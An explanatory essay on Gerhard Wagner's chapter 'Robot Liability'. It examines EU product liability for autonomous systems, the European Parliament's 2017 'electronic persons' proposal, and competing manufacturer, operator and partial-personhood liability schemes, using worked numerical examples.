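# Gerhard Wagner's "Robot Liability": Manufacturer Liability and Electronic Persons in EU Law

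## The proposal for electronic persons and the liability rules of the time

"Robot Liability" is a 2019 book chapter on tort law, the part of private law that deals with compensation for harm outside any contract. Gerhard Wagner, who wrote it, holds the chair for private law, commercial law and law and economics at Humboldt University of Berlin. He argues that when an autonomous system injures someone, the manufacturer should pay under the law on defective products. An autonomous system, or robot (Wagner uses the two words interchangeably), is a machine or program whose software leaves it room to decide for itself what to do in a situation. A self-driving car is the usual example. Wagner also argues against an idea the European Parliament raised in 2017, to make the robot itself an "electronic person". The robot would then have its own legal status and owe the damages in place of its maker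 or user.

Wagner first presented the argument as a talk on 12 April 2018, the opening afternoon of a colloquium in Münster. The programme, the University of Münster's *Liability for Robotics and in the Internet of Things* (2018), shows how close the event was to EU lawmaking. One of the three organisers, Dirk Staudenmayer, was a European Commission official, and the closing panel included Mady Delvaux, the member of the European Parliament who had steered the 2017 proposal. The organisers, Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer, published the papers in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things* (2019). Humboldt University also issued the chapter as a working paper, and Wagner reprinted it in *Law by Algorithm* (2021), a book he wrote with the Oxford law professor Horst Eidenmüller. The book also includes Wagner's *Robot, Inc.* (2019), a companion article from the Fordham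 Law Review that treats legal personhood for robots at greater length. Wagner had already published a German article on manufacturer liability, *Produkthaftung für autonome Systeme*, in December 2017.

### What an injured pedestrian could claim

Suppose a self-driving car fails to recognise a woman on a crossing at dusk and breaks her leg. The owner is sitting in the back and has installed every update. Under the law of the time, she could seek compensation in several ways, which differed in what she had to prove and against whom.

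The oldest rule is fault-based liability, which requires people to pay for harm they cause intentionally or by failing to take due care. The pedestrian's claim against the owner fails because the owner did nothing wrong. Somebody at the manufacturer may have been careless in designing or testing the software, but the pedestrian would have to show what that person did and why it fell short of reasonable care, and the company holds the evidence.

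Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm caused, whether or not anyone was careless. Legislators introduced it for dangerous machines. Lohsse and colleagues give the example of the steam train, whose sparks endangered fields and forests in the nineteenth century; cars, aeroplanes and nuclear power stations followed in the twentieth. These rules were almost entirely national. In Germany and Austria, the person who keeps a car is strictly liable for injuries it causes on the road, even if it has no driver. There the pedestrian could already recover from the owner, in practice from the owner's insurer, without proving anything about the software. Who should bear the cost in the end remained open.

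Her third route is a product liability claim against the manufacturer. In the EU, product liability rested on *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), which *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) repeals. Article 1 of the 1985 Directive makes the producer liable for damage caused by a defect in the product. "Producer" covers the maker of the finished car, the maker of a component, and any company that puts its brand on the product or imports it into the Community. If the car maker and the supplier of a faulty sensor are both liable, the pedestrian can claim the whole sum from either.

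Article 4 of the 1985 Product Liability Directive requires the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Under Article 6, a product is defective when it lacks the safety a person has a right to expect, taking all circumstances into account. These include how the maker presented the product, what use one could reasonably expect and when it went on the market. A better model released later does not by itself make the older one defective.

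The manufacturer still had defences, and two of them mattered a good deal for software that learns. It could escape liability by proving either that the defect probably did not exist when the car went into circulation, or that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge then available. Member states could remove the second defence in their own law.

The rules also limit compensation. Death and personal injury count in full. Property damage counts only above a threshold of 500 ECU (the unit of account that preceded the euro), and only for things meant for private use and mainly used that way. The pedestrian's broken phone might qualify if it was expensive enough, but a delivery company's van would not. She has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer, and her right lapses altogether ten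 years after the car entered circulation. Article 16 let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, at no less than 70 million ECU. A fleet of self-driving cars that all run the same software closely fits that description, though the drafters can hardly have had such cars in mind.

EUR-Lex's summary *Defective products* describes this regime as liability without fault, and lawyers often call it strict liability. Wagner disagrees with the label in his short account of the paper, *Robot Liability* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018), because the pedestrian must still prove a defect. Deciding whether a design is defective, he points out, involves much the same weighing of risks and precautions as deciding whether someone was negligent. "Pure" strict liability would require neither fault nor defect. Much of the confusion about Wagner's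 proposal comes from treating these two kinds of liability as the same.

Limited liability, a rule of company law, also bears on the electronic person. If the car belongs to a small taxi company with assets of €50,000 and the pedestrian's damages come to €200,000, the company owes the full sum but can pay only €50,000. Its shareholders may lose what they invested but generally owe nothing more, so the pedestrian is left €150,000 short unless the company has insurance.

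### The Parliament's resolution of February 2017

The European Parliament thought these rules inadequate for robots. On 16 February 2017 it adopted a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), by 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary of the vote. The resolution only asked the Commission to draft legislation, because under the EU treaties the Parliament can request legislation but the Commission drafts it.

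The European Parliament argued in the recitals that the more autonomous robots become, the less one can treat them as simple tools in someone's hands. Where a robot makes its own decisions, the Parliament reasoned, the traditional rules would no longer identify who has to pay. It added that the 1985 Directive could cover only a robot's "manufacturing defects", and that robots that learn from their own experience behave in ways nobody can foresee.

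Some of this overstates the gap. Article 6 of the Directive is not limited to manufacturing defects, and a badly designed car can also lack the safety people are entitled to expect. Under national rules that make the keeper of a car strictly liable, the keeper pays regardless of why the car did what it did. The point about learning is better founded, because the manufacturer's two defences would be most useful against claims over behaviour that a robot acquires after sale.

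The resolution left most questions about remedies open. It asked the Commission to study whether a future law should follow strict liability or a "risk management" approach. As the Parliament described it, strict liability would require proof only of the damage and of a causal link to the robot's harmful functioning. Risk management would hold liable whoever can, in the circumstances, minimise risks and deal with their consequences, whether or not they were negligent. In the pedestrian's case, this could be the car maker or perhaps a fleet operator, and the resolution has no test for choosing between them.

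Paragraph 56 comes closest to a principle for dividing responsibility among several people. Liability should be proportional to the instructions given to the robot and to its degree of autonomy, so the longer a robot's training, the greater its trainer's responsibility. But under the same paragraph, skills that come from training should not be confused with skills the robot taught itself. A court would probably struggle to separate the two in a car whose software learns from driving data. The paragraph ends with the statement that, at least for now, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

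The Parliament made more definite proposals about insurance and compensation. It suggested compulsory insurance modelled on car insurance, except that it should cover everyone in the chain who might be responsible. It also suggested a fund to pay victims where no insurance existed. In paragraph 59, it listed options for the Commission to examine. One was to limit the liability of a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user in return for paying into a compensation fund or jointly taking out insurance. Another was a public register where people could use a robot's number to look up details of its fund, including the contributors and the limits of liability for property damage.

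Electronic persons come last on that list. The Commission was to consider creating a specific legal status "in the long run", so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots would be electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they cause. The annex, which sets out what the Parliament wanted in the requested law, includes compulsory insurance and the fund in its part on civil liability, but not electronic persons. Delvaux told the plenary the day before the vote that there was no question of assimilating robots to human beings, as Kalogeraki reported in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) for The Parliament Magazine. Wagner was therefore arguing against an idea the Parliament had asked the Commission to explore, not a bill. Still, it was the first item in the debate that would have changed who can owe damages, and the fund and the register would have given such a robot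 the means to pay them.

Wagner also read the resolution as relying on the liability of the robot's user, as he wrote on the Oxford Law Blogs. The text only partly supports this reading. Paragraph 59 mentions "producers, or owners" as those who might have to insure, and the annex would require the producer to insure. Wagner could fairly object that the Parliament never settled which of them should bear the cost.

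### Wagner's yardstick

Wagner applies the standard of law and economics, which judges legal rules by their effects on behaviour and cost. By this standard, a good liability rule keeps the total cost of accidents low. That total consists of the losses from accidents, the precautions people take to prevent them, the burden of bearing risk, and the expense of running the system, including lawyers, courts and claims departments.

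To take invented figures, suppose a better night camera adds €100 to the cost of each car and prevents accidents that would have cost an average of €250 per car. Fitting it lowers the combined cost of accidents and precautions by €150. If the camera costs €400 instead, fitting it raises the total by €150, and by this measure it should be left out, even though a few more pedestrians will be hurt. A manufacturer that pays for the accidents has reason to fit the €100 camera but not the €400 one, while a manufacturer that pays for none of them has little reason to fit either unless buyers insist.

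Risk-bearing matters because a loss of €200,000 is ruinous for one person but amounts to a few euros each when spread over thousands of car buyers or policyholders. Administration matters when the law routes compensation through an extra party. If the car's owner has to pay the pedestrian first and the owner's insurer then sues the manufacturer (lawyers call this recourse), one accident produces two disputes. Wagner considers the second wasteful if the manufacturer should have paid from the start.

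By the same standard, those who carry on an activity should also pay its full cost. Injuries caused by self-driving cars are an externalised cost if neither the makers nor the users pay for them. The cars are then too cheap, so people buy more of them and drive them further than they would if the price included the cost of the injuries. A manufacturer with a safer system also gets no price advantage from it.

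Wagner does not deny that victims should be compensated, but he thinks this aim cannot determine who should pay. The pedestrian is equally well compensated whether €200,000 comes from the owner, the car maker, an insurer or a public fund. The aim of compensation does rule out a payer who has no money, which is a real objection to making a robot without assets liable. Among solvent payers, the choice has to depend on prevention and cost.

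Wagner also rejects the idea that the law should spare new technology from liability while it matures. Many at the time worried that liability would hold back innovation. The Parliament wanted rules that did not stifle it, and Lohsse and colleagues stressed the need not to discourage companies from selling smart products or people from buying them. But an exemption shifts the costs of accidents to the injured, who then subsidise the industry, without reducing the accidents themselves. A technology that reduces accidents should not need an exemption, since it will incur lower liability costs than the technology it replaces.

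This last step depends on human drivers and the makers of ordinary cars also paying for all the harm they cause. If they pay for only part of it, full liability for self-driving cars could slow the switch to a safer technology. That is a reason to correct the rules for ordinary cars, but it also means that full liability for robots alone may not lead to the fewest accidents overall.

### The thesis

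Wagner applies the yardstick to robots and identifies the manufacturer as the party to hold liable, because control over how the car behaves has moved from the driver to the company that writes its software. In Wagner's view, liability should for now centre on the manufacturer under product liability, which means liability for defects. This position is more guarded than the strict manufacturer liability that people often say the chapter supports. The user remains liable for fault, such as tampering with the car or misusing it. Wagner considers this sufficient as long as hardware and software come as one package that the user cannot alter.

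Wagner would turn to liability without a defect only if victims find it too hard in practice to prove a defect in an autonomous system. The table of contents of Eidenmüller and Wagner lists the chapter's discussion of this idea under the heading "Burden of Proof – Strict Liability as a Response?"

Wagner rejects electronic persons for the time being, mainly because they would shield manufacturers and users from liability, much as a company shields its shareholders. On the Oxford Law Blogs, he advised policymakers to concentrate on product liability until "unbundling", the separate sale of hardware and software that users combine themselves, occurs on a significant scale. After that, an injured pedestrian might face several companies that each blame the others, and Wagner accepts that an electronic person with compulsory insurance could then help the pedestrian.

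## Why the manufacturer should be liable, and how strictly

Wagner bases his case for manufacturer liability on who controls the machine. The driver of an ordinary car chooses its speed and direction, but the occupant of a self-driving car is only a passenger. In *Liability Rules for the Digital Age*, Wagner (2022) compares the occupant to a bus passenger, whom nobody would hold liable for the bus's accidents. The manufacturer has to lock the occupant out of the controls because letting a passenger interfere would be too dangerous.

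Control over lawnmowers has also shifted from the user to the manufacturer, on a smaller scale. The owner of a robot lawnmower decides when and where it runs, but its sensors and software determine whether it stops in front of a child's foot, and the owner can neither read nor change them. Every mower of the same model runs the same program, a point Wagner makes about self-driving cars on the Oxford Law Blogs. The manufacturer can therefore correct a fault in all of them with one update, while an owner can at most keep children away from one mower.

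Wagner concludes that the manufacturer is the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. Identifying that party usually means comparing the precautions each side could take. A bicycle maker could fit better brakes, for example, but the rider could also go more slowly. With a closed product, which the user cannot alter, the user can take hardly any precautions. Making the manufacturer pay for accidents gives it a reason to improve the software, which would stay the same if the user had to pay instead.

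The case for manufacturer liability depends on how far control has moved from users to manufacturers. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, expect that AI systems will not be fully autonomous in the foreseeable future, so the people involved still need incentives to take care. They also consider it outdated to think of the traditional producer as the one who controls the risks, since software developers and operators may cause harm too. Wagner counts anyone who helps to program the system as a manufacturer, so developers fit his argument, but operators do not fit as easily. If a car still needs someone to watch the road and take over, that person keeps some control, and the case for holding only the manufacturer liable is weaker. Zech (2021), in *Liability for AI*, adds that when a system learns, some control passes from the programmer to whoever trains it,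 which may be a separate company.

Under Wagner's approach, users remain liable for fault, and car keepers remain strictly liable where national law already makes them so. Germany confirmed in 2021 that its strict liability rule for keepers covers autonomous cars. The owner's insurer can therefore pay an injured pedestrian first and then seek reimbursement from the manufacturer.

The manufacturer's incentive then depends on the insurer suing, and the insurer has to prove a defect just as the pedestrian would. An insurer that has handled hundreds of claims involving the same model is probably better at this than she is. If the insurer does not sue, car owners pay the cost through their premiums. The cost can still reach the manufacturer indirectly if insurers charge more for the worse models and buyers notice.

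### The case for making operators pay

Operators still decide how much and where a system runs. A delivery company can send its robots out all night or only in the afternoon, through an industrial estate or past a school. Fault-based liability does little to influence these choices, because running a well-made robot for many hours is not careless. Under strict liability, the company pays for every accident, so it has to include accidents in the cost of each extra trip. Economists call this an effect on the activity level rather than the level of care.

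Operators are also easier to find. The pedestrian can read a number plate, but she cannot tell whether the problem came from the car maker, a sensor supplier or a company that sends the car map data. Zech observes that one can always identify the robot that did the physical damage and the people who might be liable for it. It is much harder to trace who put faulty data into a network of connected machines.

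Wagner names two German law professors, Gerald Spindler and Philipp Hacker, as calling for strict operator liability, though neither would limit it to operators. Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, proposes it for both manufacturers and professional users of high-risk systems, and would leave consumers liable only for fault. Citing Wagner's chapter, he also agrees that manufacturers can usually avoid defects at the least cost. Li and colleagues cite Spindler's chapter in the Münster volume for the view that developers should be strictly liable even without a defect. Zech thinks strict liability suits manufacturers and operators of new technology because they know more about its risks than legislators or judges do. He does not extend this reasoning to consumers, who lack such knowledge.

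The three scholars therefore disagree with Wagner less about the manufacturer than about whether professional operators should also be strictly liable. *Liability for Robots I* (2021) treats robots as partly under a human operator's control. It announces a model, presented in a companion paper, that combines negligence rules with strict liability for manufacturers. The European Parliament has focused more on operators. Its 2020 draft law placed strict liability mainly on them, and *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for its legal affairs committee, still recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, centred on a single responsible operator.

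Wagner replied in 2022 that the operator is the wrong person to sue, and that manufacturers can deal with the activity level through prices. A manufacturer that has to pay for accidents can charge customers according to how much they use the system, as motor insurers already do. Suppose accidents cost half a cent per kilometre (an invented figure). A robot taxi that covers 80,000 kilometres a year should then be charged €400, and a retired couple's car that covers 4,000 should be charged €20. A charge per kilometre achieves this, while a flat addition to the price of every car would overcharge the couple and undercharge the taxi firm.

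Such charges are practical for a car that stays connected to its maker, but harder to arrange for a lawnmower sold once in a shop. Distance is also a crude measure of risk, since driving a kilometre past a school when pupils are arriving is riskier than driving a kilometre on a motorway. Wagner's reply works well for some products, but operators' choices may still matter.

Zech raises a problem with strict operator liability that supports Wagner's argument. If an operator who took every precaution has to pay while an earlier contributor who was careless escapes liability, that contributor has less reason to improve. The contributor could be the manufacturer if the operator has no effective recourse against it. Zech also regards the strict liability of German car owners as mainly a way to spread losses rather than prevent them.

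### When is software defective?

Under product liability, the manufacturer pays only for harm caused by defects. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the manufacturer's own design, for instance when an interrupted download leaves one car with only part of its software. Faulty instructions also count as a defect. A design defect affects every car of the model, and Hacker expects most AI cases to depend on whether the design was defective.

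Wagner thinks courts judging a design have to compare the cost of a safer design with the harm it would prevent. They can't rely only on how much safety people expect, because most people have never thought about the level of safety or what it costs. Hacker reports that the German Federal Court of Justice made the comparison of cost and harm part of the test in a 2009 case about airbags.

A court can fairly easily compare a car's night camera with a better one. The comparison is harder for software that learns, because its behaviour comes from training data and there is often no single part to compare. A system may also keep learning after sale, so the car that hits the pedestrian may no longer behave as it did when it left the factory. Hacker thinks this second difficulty is smaller than it looks, because systems keep learning only if their developers set them up to do so, and a court can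 trace the later behaviour back to that decision.

Under one proposal, the human driver test, a car is defective if a competent human driver would have avoided the accident. Hacker attributes this approach to the German scholars Georg Borges and Christian Gomille. In May 2016, a Tesla drove into a truck crossing the road, and the car's occupant died. By Hacker's account, the car's Autopilot had mistaken the truck for a distant bridge. An alert human would not have made that mistake, so the car would clearly be defective under this test. But Wagner points out that machines and people fail in different ways. Software does not get tired, but it may cause accidents that drivers could easily avoid.

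An invented example shows the effects of the human driver test. Three manufacturers each have 100,000 self-driving cars on the road. Their fleets cause 100, 110 and 120 accidents a year, and each accident costs €50,000. Human drivers would cause 1,000 accidents over the same distance. A human would have avoided 60 of the first fleet's 100 accidents, so its maker pays €3 million a year for those 60. Courts also treat the software in all 100,000 of its cars as defective, even though the fleet causes 900 fewer accidents than human drivers would. The maker pays nothing for the other 40 accidents, even if a cheap improvement would have prevented them.

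The optimal algorithm test takes the best software on the market as its standard. The first maker meets that standard by definition, so it pays nothing for the €5 million of harm its cars cause. The second maker's software falls short and is therefore defective, so the second maker pays for all 110 accidents, or €5.5 million. Its fleet causes only ten more accidents than the first maker's, worth €500,000, but a court could not limit its liability to those ten because nobody can identify them among the 110. Wagner objected that such a rule would leave room for only one winner, and Hacker repeats the objection.

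Under pure strict liability, the first maker would pay €5 million and the second €5.5 million, so the difference in what they pay would equal the difference in harm. Either maker would save €50,000 for every accident it prevents, and no court would have to choose a standard.

Another test is based on the whole fleet's accident record rather than a single accident. Hacker favours this approach and refers to Wagner's chapter for its outlines and limits. It fits how manufacturers work, since they train software for the whole fleet rather than for one situation. But a court needs a benchmark to judge the record. If the benchmark is human drivers, all three fleets pass easily and no manufacturer pays, so the third has no reason to catch up with the first. If it is the safest fleet, the second and third fail, and the problem with the optimal algorithm test returns.

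Hacker proposes an intermediate standard. Software that performs worse than people would count as defective unless the maker can justify it. Software that performs better would still be defective if a reasonable alternative design existed. If the third maker could match the first maker's safety by spending €600,000 a year, and this would prevent 20 accidents causing €1 million of harm in total, its present software would be defective. It would not be defective if the improvement cost €2 million. Comparing the cost of a safer design with the harm it would prevent is the right test in economic terms. But a court can apply it only if it knows what different software would have cost and achieved, and the manufacturer knows far more about that than anyone else in the case.

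The French law professor Jean-Sébastien Borghetti doubted that defect was a workable basis for liability here. In his chapter of the Münster volume, "How can Artificial Intelligence be Defective?", he considered comparing the software with human beings and with other algorithms, and found neither comparison satisfactory. If he is right, better evidence would be of limited help to injured people, because a court with all the facts could still be unsure what to compare the software with.

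### Proving a defect, or doing without one

Wagner acknowledges that the pedestrian has to prove a defect in a program she typically cannot obtain or analyse. In 2019 he placed some hope in recorded data, since a self-driving car can store what its sensors registered and how the software responded. These records may be more reliable than a shaken driver's memory.

Such a record would settle some cases. If the camera registered the woman and the car did not brake, she has good evidence of a malfunction. If the software worked as its makers intended but recognised her too late, the record shows how the accident happened but not that better software was available at a reasonable cost. To prove that, she needs information about the fleet and alternative designs, and someone who can interpret it. Hacker warns that expert witnesses are expensive enough to keep people from enforcing their claims.

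If recorded data do not solve the problem, Wagner's first fallback is to reverse the burden of proof, so the manufacturer must show that the software was not defective. The party with the data would then pay for the analysis. But a manufacturer that proves there was no defect still owes the pedestrian nothing. Wagner is cautious even about easing the burden of proof, and in 2022 he opposed a proposed presumption of defect for technically complex cases. He saw no grounds for a court to assume a defect if the product had complied with the safety rules and not malfunctioned, and the manufacturer had disclosed everything.

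The second fallback is to drop the defect requirement. In 2022 Wagner wrote that legislators should consider this for a future dominated by AI systems, but that the current state of the technology did not justify such a radical step. He argued that mass harm from AI was still a distant scenario, and that AI would probably not cause more harm than systems under human control. He also thought it hard to justify different rules for AI and conventional products, and saw no prospect of dropping the defect requirement for both.

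This restraint does not fit easily with his argument about incentives. If the first maker's software is not defective, the maker pays for none of the €5 million of harm its fleet causes each year. That is €50 a year for each of its 100,000 cars, which it does not have to include in the price. Wagner himself holds that those who carry on an activity should pay its full cost, and Zech and Hacker defend strict liability on this ground. Zech also cites an earlier work by Wagner for the idea that strict liability makes use of what private parties know about risks.

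A low accident rate does not count against strict liability, because fewer accidents already mean lower liability costs. Wagner makes the same argument against exempting new technology.

His worry about separate rules is more persuasive. In Germany, if someone injures a neighbour with an ordinary lawnmower, without carelessness and without any defect in the machine, nobody owes the neighbour anything. If the makers of robot mowers had to pay in the same situation, they would bear a cost that makers of ordinary mowers do not, and some buyers might stay with ordinary mowers, which are more dangerous.

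This distortion is much smaller for cars in Germany and France, because the keeper is strictly liable whether a person or a program drives. In the fleet example, insurers would pay out about €500 a year per car for human drivers and €50 for the first fleet, and owners' premiums would reflect the difference. The keeper must also compensate the pedestrian when the software had no defect. Wagner can therefore wait before dropping the defect requirement for cars, but largely because keepers already bear the kind of strict liability that he opposes for operators of AI systems in general.

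Other machines do not always have this backstop. French law makes people strictly liable for harm done by objects in their charge, which would cover a robot lawnmower. German law imposes strict liability only for specific sources of danger, such as cars and aircraft. If a robot mower injured someone in Germany, and the machine had no defect and its owner was not at fault, the victim would bear the loss alone under the rule Wagner defended in 2022.

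## Why Wagner rejects electronic persons, and the case he leaves open

If a robot mower were an electronic person, it would itself owe damages to a neighbour it injured, even if nobody could point to a defect or a careless act. Wagner argues that this would usually leave victims worse off, because a claim against a machine is worth only what the machine can pay.

### What legal status is for

On the Oxford Law Blogs, Wagner dismisses the question of whether machines are intelligent or humanlike enough to count as persons, which has occupied much of the debate about electronic persons. He treats legal status as a "functional concept", meaning that lawmakers grant it to achieve some purpose, and no biological, intellectual or ethical property decides who gets it. A company can own property and be sued without having feelings, for example, while a dog's feelings don't entitle it to own anything.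 For robots, Wagner asks how making the robot owe the damages would affect accidents and victims.

Legal practice mostly supports him. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, notes that temples in India and a river in New Zealand have legal personality, and concludes that most legal systems could extend it to AI if they chose to. Courts also tend to wait for legislators. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, cite Nadia Banteka's study of US case law, in which the most common condition for recognising an artificial entity as a person was a basis in statute (45%).

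Human beings fit the functional view less well. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) distinguish persons that the law creates, such as companies, from persons that it recognises because of what they are. A newborn child, for example, is a legal person whether or not this lowers the cost of accidents. Alexander and colleagues expect questions about this second kind of personhood to arise for some future AI systems, for example if people want to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance. But they think the law may be able to handle today's liability cases while still classifying AI as an object. Wagner's view is therefore convincing on who should owe damages, even if it doesn't explain every kind of legal person.

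The functional view alone does not rule out electronic persons. Claudio Novelli of the University of Bologna gives a functionalist argument for AI personhood, based mainly on liability. Wagner therefore needs a further argument about consequences, which he takes from company law.

Companies show that lawmakers can make a legal person out of something that is neither human nor conscious, which supports the case for electronic persons. But companies also protect the people behind them from liability, and Chesterman observes that investors often set them up for that reason. If a robot became a legal person in the same sense, its maker and user would get that protection.

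### Who pays when the robot owes the damages

Suppose the self-driving car that broke the pedestrian's leg is an electronic person, and it alone owes her €200,000. The car has no money, so she wins in court but collects nothing. The manufacturer could have improved the software, but neither it nor the owner has to pay for the accident. Liability can't deter the car either, because it has no assets to lose. Wagner concludes that such a rule would destroy the incentive to take care.

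Lawmakers accept similar protection from liability for companies because it encourages people to invest in new businesses. Novelli and colleagues doubt that this reason applies to AI systems, where it is harder to find a group of people pursuing a common purpose. A company also has people who react to losses. Shareholders can lose their investment, and Chesterman points out that penalties on companies are aimed at human managers. A robot with no money of its own has nobody who would react to losses in this way.

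The pedestrian also differs from many of a company's creditors. A bank that lends to a limited company can charge more interest or ask the owners for a guarantee. The pedestrian never agreed to deal with the car and had no chance to negotiate.

Anyone can already get this shield by putting a fleet of robots into a limited company, but electronic persons would divide the money into much smaller portions. Suppose a taxi firm has 100 cars and assets of €5 million. At present, the pedestrian can claim her €200,000 from the whole €5 million. If the firm split its assets equally among 100 electronic persons, one for each car, she could claim only the €50,000 that belonged to the car that hit her.

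Novelli and colleagues trace the shield objection to a 2017 article by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. These three worry less than Wagner about incentives and more about whether victims could enforce their rights at all. The International Tin Council is an example of this problem from outside robotics. A group of states used the Council to try to corner the world tin market, and it ran up debts that it could not pay when the price collapsed. Its creditors failed to recover the money from the member states in the English courts, because their contracts were with the Council and the judges found no rule that made the states liable for its debts.

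Courts can hold a company's owners liable, which lawyers call piercing the veil, but they rarely do. The method assumes that somebody is using the company as a front, whereas a robot may have nobody directing it once it is in use. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant therefore recommended against personhood for robots, while Wagner would reconsider the idea if the market changed.

### Giving the robot money

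Supporters of electronic persons can reply that the law could ensure robots are able to pay damages. Lawmakers could require robots to have a minimum amount of capital, as company law sometimes does for companies. They could also require liability insurance, as they do for cars.

Wagner prefers insurance to making each robot hold its own funds because insurance requires much less money. Suppose each robot in a fleet of 100,000 has a 1% chance of causing one serious accident during its working life. If every robot had to hold €1 million, €100 billion would sit in separate accounts. An insurer covering the whole fleet up to €1 million per accident would expect about 1,000 claims. It would need up to €1 billion to pay them, plus a reserve in case there were more claims than expected.

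Whether the robot has its own capital or insurance, the money has to come from manufacturers and users. Wagner wrote in 2022 that the electronic person would then be a "mere conduit" between the victim and the parties who ultimately pay. This would be rather pointless, and it could also harm victims, who bear the rest of the loss once the robot's capital or insurance runs out.

The ceiling also weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. In an invented example, a robot has a 1% risk of causing an accident that costs €3 million, and the manufacturer could remove that risk for €15,000. The expected harm is 1% of €3 million, or €30,000, so the fix is worth making, and a manufacturer that has to pay for all the harm will make it.

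Now suppose the robot is an electronic person insured for up to €1 million, and the manufacturer pays the premium. Even if the insurer calculates the risk exactly and adds nothing for its own costs, the premium is only €10,000, because the insurer will never pay more than €1 million. The fix would cost €15,000 and save only €10,000 in premiums, so the manufacturer leaves the robot as it is. If the accident happens, the victim is left with €2 million in uncompensated losses.

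A ceiling still leaves the manufacturer with reason to take some precautions. It would still make a fix that cost €8,000, and it would make the €15,000 fix if the ceiling were above €1.5 million. How much the ceiling weakens the incentive to take precautions therefore depends on how large the worst accidents are compared with the insurance. A generous ceiling might cover practically all the damage a lawnmower could cause, but a lorry that hit a crowded bus could cause damage above it.

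Ordinary car insurance also has ceilings, but an insured person who is liable still owes whatever the policy does not cover. The electronic person would remove that remaining debt. Wagner's argument is strongest for large manufacturers with plenty to lose. A small manufacturer with only €1 million in assets would have the same weak incentive even without an electronic person, because it could not pay more than that. Compulsory insurance would help there, provided the manufacturer also stayed liable above the ceiling.

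Wagner does not rule out that there may be good reasons to limit what a manufacturer has to pay, but he wants lawmakers to discuss such a limit openly and set it directly, as Article 16 of the 1985 Directive allowed. A limit that comes with a new legal status is easier to overlook, particularly if the public debate is about whether robots deserve to be persons.

### Products that users put together

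Wagner's objections assume that the robot is a closed product. They are much weaker if users buy the hardware and software separately or change the safety features themselves.

A farmer might buy a small tractor from one company and navigation software from another, then add a free program for recognising obstacles. If the tractor ran over a walker's foot, the tractor maker could blame the navigation software, its developer could blame the free program, and both could blame the farmer for combining them. To claim against any of the producers, the walker would have to prove that a particular part was defective, and she may not know which one to investigate.

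If the tractor were an insured electronic person, she would have to claim only against the tractor. Its insurer would pay her and then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. On the Oxford Law Blogs, Wagner calls this a "one-stop-shop" and notes that it would also shift the burden of proof to the insurers. If nobody could find out which part had failed, the insurer would bear the loss.

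Elsewhere Wagner criticises arrangements that turn one accident into two disputes. He accepts the second dispute here because someone has to work out which component was at fault in any case, and an insurer can do this better than an injured walker. But the ceiling remains, and the developer of a bad navigation program has reason to improve it only if the insurer usually identifies and sues the developer, or if premiums rise for tractors that use the program.

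The tractor also probably doesn't need to be a legal person. Lawmakers could require insurance for every such machine and let victims claim directly from the insurer. Chesterman similarly argues that paying victims from a central fund would be much like compulsory insurance, and that the robot's personality would be "a mere formality". Wagner's exception is a good argument for giving the walker a single insurer to claim from, but a weaker argument for creating electronic persons.

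Wagner's advice to wait for unbundling makes sense because the buyer of a closed product, and anyone it injures, can already identify its manufacturer. An electronic person would add little for the victim and would shield the manufacturer from liability. In 2022, Wagner still regarded the idea as science fiction.

Cars and mowers mostly still fit this description, but AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own, often do not. One company may train the underlying model, another may build a product on it, and the customer may connect that product to email, payments and other software. Wagner's condition could therefore be met sooner for agents than for the machines he mainly had in mind.

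Treating each system as a separate electronic person would be less useful when many systems interact. Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, give the example of the 2010 flash crash on the US stock market, when trading algorithms reinforced one another's behaviour. If each algorithm were a person, the victims would have to find the one responsible, and possibly no single algorithm was at fault. Beckers and Teubner propose that the industry finance a compensation fund for such cases, with contributions based on each company's market share and ability to solve the problem.

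### Legal capacity without a shield

Gunther Teubner, a German scholar of private law and legal sociology, also proposes a legal status for software, but his would not shield the people or companies behind it from liability. In *Digital Personhood?*, Teubner (2018) would give software agents limited legal capacity to act for a person or company. An agent could make contracts that bind the company. If the agent misbehaved, its conduct would itself count as a breach of duty, and the company would be liable for it.

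The model is an employer's liability for employees. If a delivery driver carelessly injures someone at work, the employer may have to pay even if it chose and supervised the driver well. A company is not currently liable for its software in this way, because the law does not treat software as someone who can be careless. Beckers and Teubner therefore see a gap in liability when software causes harm although all the humans involved took proper care.

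Beckers and Teubner give the example of a Hong Kong investor who sued over a computer called K1, which searched online sources to gauge investors' mood and predict US stock futures. He lost more than $20 million on a single day in February 2018. Product liability would not help in such a case even if K1 were defective, because the 1985 Directive does not cover trading losses. Under their proposed rule, whoever delegated the task to the computer would be liable if the computer acted wrongfully, and compensation could include purely financial losses.

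Wagner's shield objection does not apply to this proposal, because the user or company remains liable with all its assets and Beckers and Teubner also keep the manufacturer's product liability. Schirmer (2019), in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, also argues for partial legal capacity, a status halfway between object and person. Such proposals are possible because the law can grant some parts of legal personality without others. Novelli and colleagues note that a child can own property but usually needs a guardian to make contracts. Lawmakers could similarly let software make contracts without letting it owe damages in anyone's place.

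Wagner still has reason to object, because the proposal makes the user liable. If a retired couple let their car drive itself and it injured the pedestrian, they would have to pay for a driving decision they could not influence. Beckers and Teubner reply that the user took on the risk by choosing to delegate the task. This is persuasive for a broker who uses trading software to earn fees, but less so for the couple, who chose to delegate in roughly the way a bus passenger does.

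When humans and software work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions, Beckers and Teubner would divide liability among the network's members according to benefit and control. If one company coordinates the network centrally through contracts, they would hold that company liable first. They expect it usually to be the producer, which brings their answer close to Wagner's.

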